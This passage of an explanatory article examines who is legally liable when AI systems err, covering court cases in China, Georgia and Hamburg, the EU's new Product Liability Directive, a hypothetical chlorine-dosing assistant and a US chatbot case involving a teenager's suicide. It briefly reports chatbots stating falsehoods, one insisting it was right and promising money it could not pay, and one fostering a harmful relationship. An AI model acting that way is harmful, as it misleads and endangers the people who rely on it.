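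In China, by contrast, a court ruled for the provider. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a student whose chatbot gave false information about a university campus, insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The student sued for compensation on the basis of that promise. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because an AI is not a legal person and its promise did not bind the company. The court also held that the provider would be liable only if it was at fault, and that it had displayed warnings and taken steps against hallucination. The student had also suffered no actual harm.

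Defamation claims can also depend on whether anybody believed the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT had warned about errors, and Walters could show neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss. German law can be stricter, because an order to stop repeating a falsehood does not require proof of financial damage. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated that taxpayers funded a campaign group.

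Cai's article presents the recent cases as a sign that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing hallucination. Providers may have that duty, but those in Hangzhou and Georgia won their cases, and their warnings helped. A warning is much less useful to a company when the injured person never saw it, as would be likely if the chlorine assistant's advice harmed people who drink a town's water.

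### When an error injures someone in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if they took all reasonable care. The old directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software on its own was a product. The new one counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

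The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nothing in the directive makes every false output a defect. An error rate of one wrong dose in 18,250 may or may not be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court would probably look at the instructions, the foreseeable use and the available safeguards. A supplier that knew errors were ten times as common on muddy mornings, but provided no check at those times, would be in a weak position.

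If the assistant recommends 1.5 mg/L, the operator accepts it and sewage in the river makes residents ill, the residents could claim against the company that supplied the assistant. If the language model inside the assistant was defective, they could also claim against its developer as the maker of a component. The supplier could not reduce what it owed the residents by blaming the operator, although it might recover part of the money from the water company afterwards. The residents may be able to claim against the water company instead, since tap water is probably a product too and the water company its manufacturer.

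Causation is often the hardest part to prove. If 300 people in the town had stomach illness in a week that normally brings 100 cases, the water caused about two-thirds of the cases, but no single patient can easily prove that theirs was one of them. The directive allows a court to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A two-thirds chance would probably be enough. If there had been only 150 cases, the chance for each patient would be one-third, and most claims would probably fail.

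Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, such as the assistant's logs, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. The AI Act contains such rules, but its duties for water systems do not start until December 2027, so residents would have few breaches to cite before then.

Manufacturers can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. An AI supplier could hardly use it for hallucination in general, because that fault has been well known for years, but might try to use it for an obscure failure that no test had revealed.

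Courts are less certain to treat false advice as a defect in the software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended covering aching joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the faulty advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive also says information is not a product.

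A wrong dose on a screen is probably different from the horseradish column, although a supplier could argue otherwise, particularly since language models make the same kind of unit error. The water company bought software to calculate a suitable dose, and the software failed to do that, whereas a newspaper with a mistake in it still works as a newspaper. The case for this distinction is stronger if the software sets the pump itself. Until a court decides, a supplier whose software only displays advice has a defence worth trying.

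The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a hotel's lost bookings or a false accusation in a newspaper, which still fall under contract, negligence and defamation law. Suppliers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to injured people. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over AI on the basis of fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

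An assistant put into service in November 2026 would fall under the old directive, and the same product sold in January 2027 would fall under the new one. A major update could bring the older assistant under the new rules, so the exemption may not last long for software that changes every few months.

### When an error injures someone elsewhere

American law varies by state, and courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. The most important early ruling came in May 2025 from a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot from Character Technologies. The judge allowed a product liability claim to proceed to the extent that it concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The case also concerned a harmful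 relationship with a chatbot, which is rather different from an error such as an incorrect dose or a misread allergy.

Injured patients have the more familiar option of suing the doctor or hospital for negligence. A doctor who signs a note without reading it, or follows a suggestion that a competent colleague would have questioned, can be liable whatever tool produced the note or suggestion. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, published guidance in September 2026 on how its schemes apply when hospitals use AI.

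This arrangement gives patients someone to sue, but it puts the cost on the people least able to fix the model, since a hospital can check its notes more carefully but only the developer can retrain the system that got them wrong. A buyer can shift some of the cost to the supplier by contract, and the water company should do so before it installs the assistant. Its contract could make the supplier pay for harm that results from an unannounced change of model, and require it to carry enough insurance to cover those payments.
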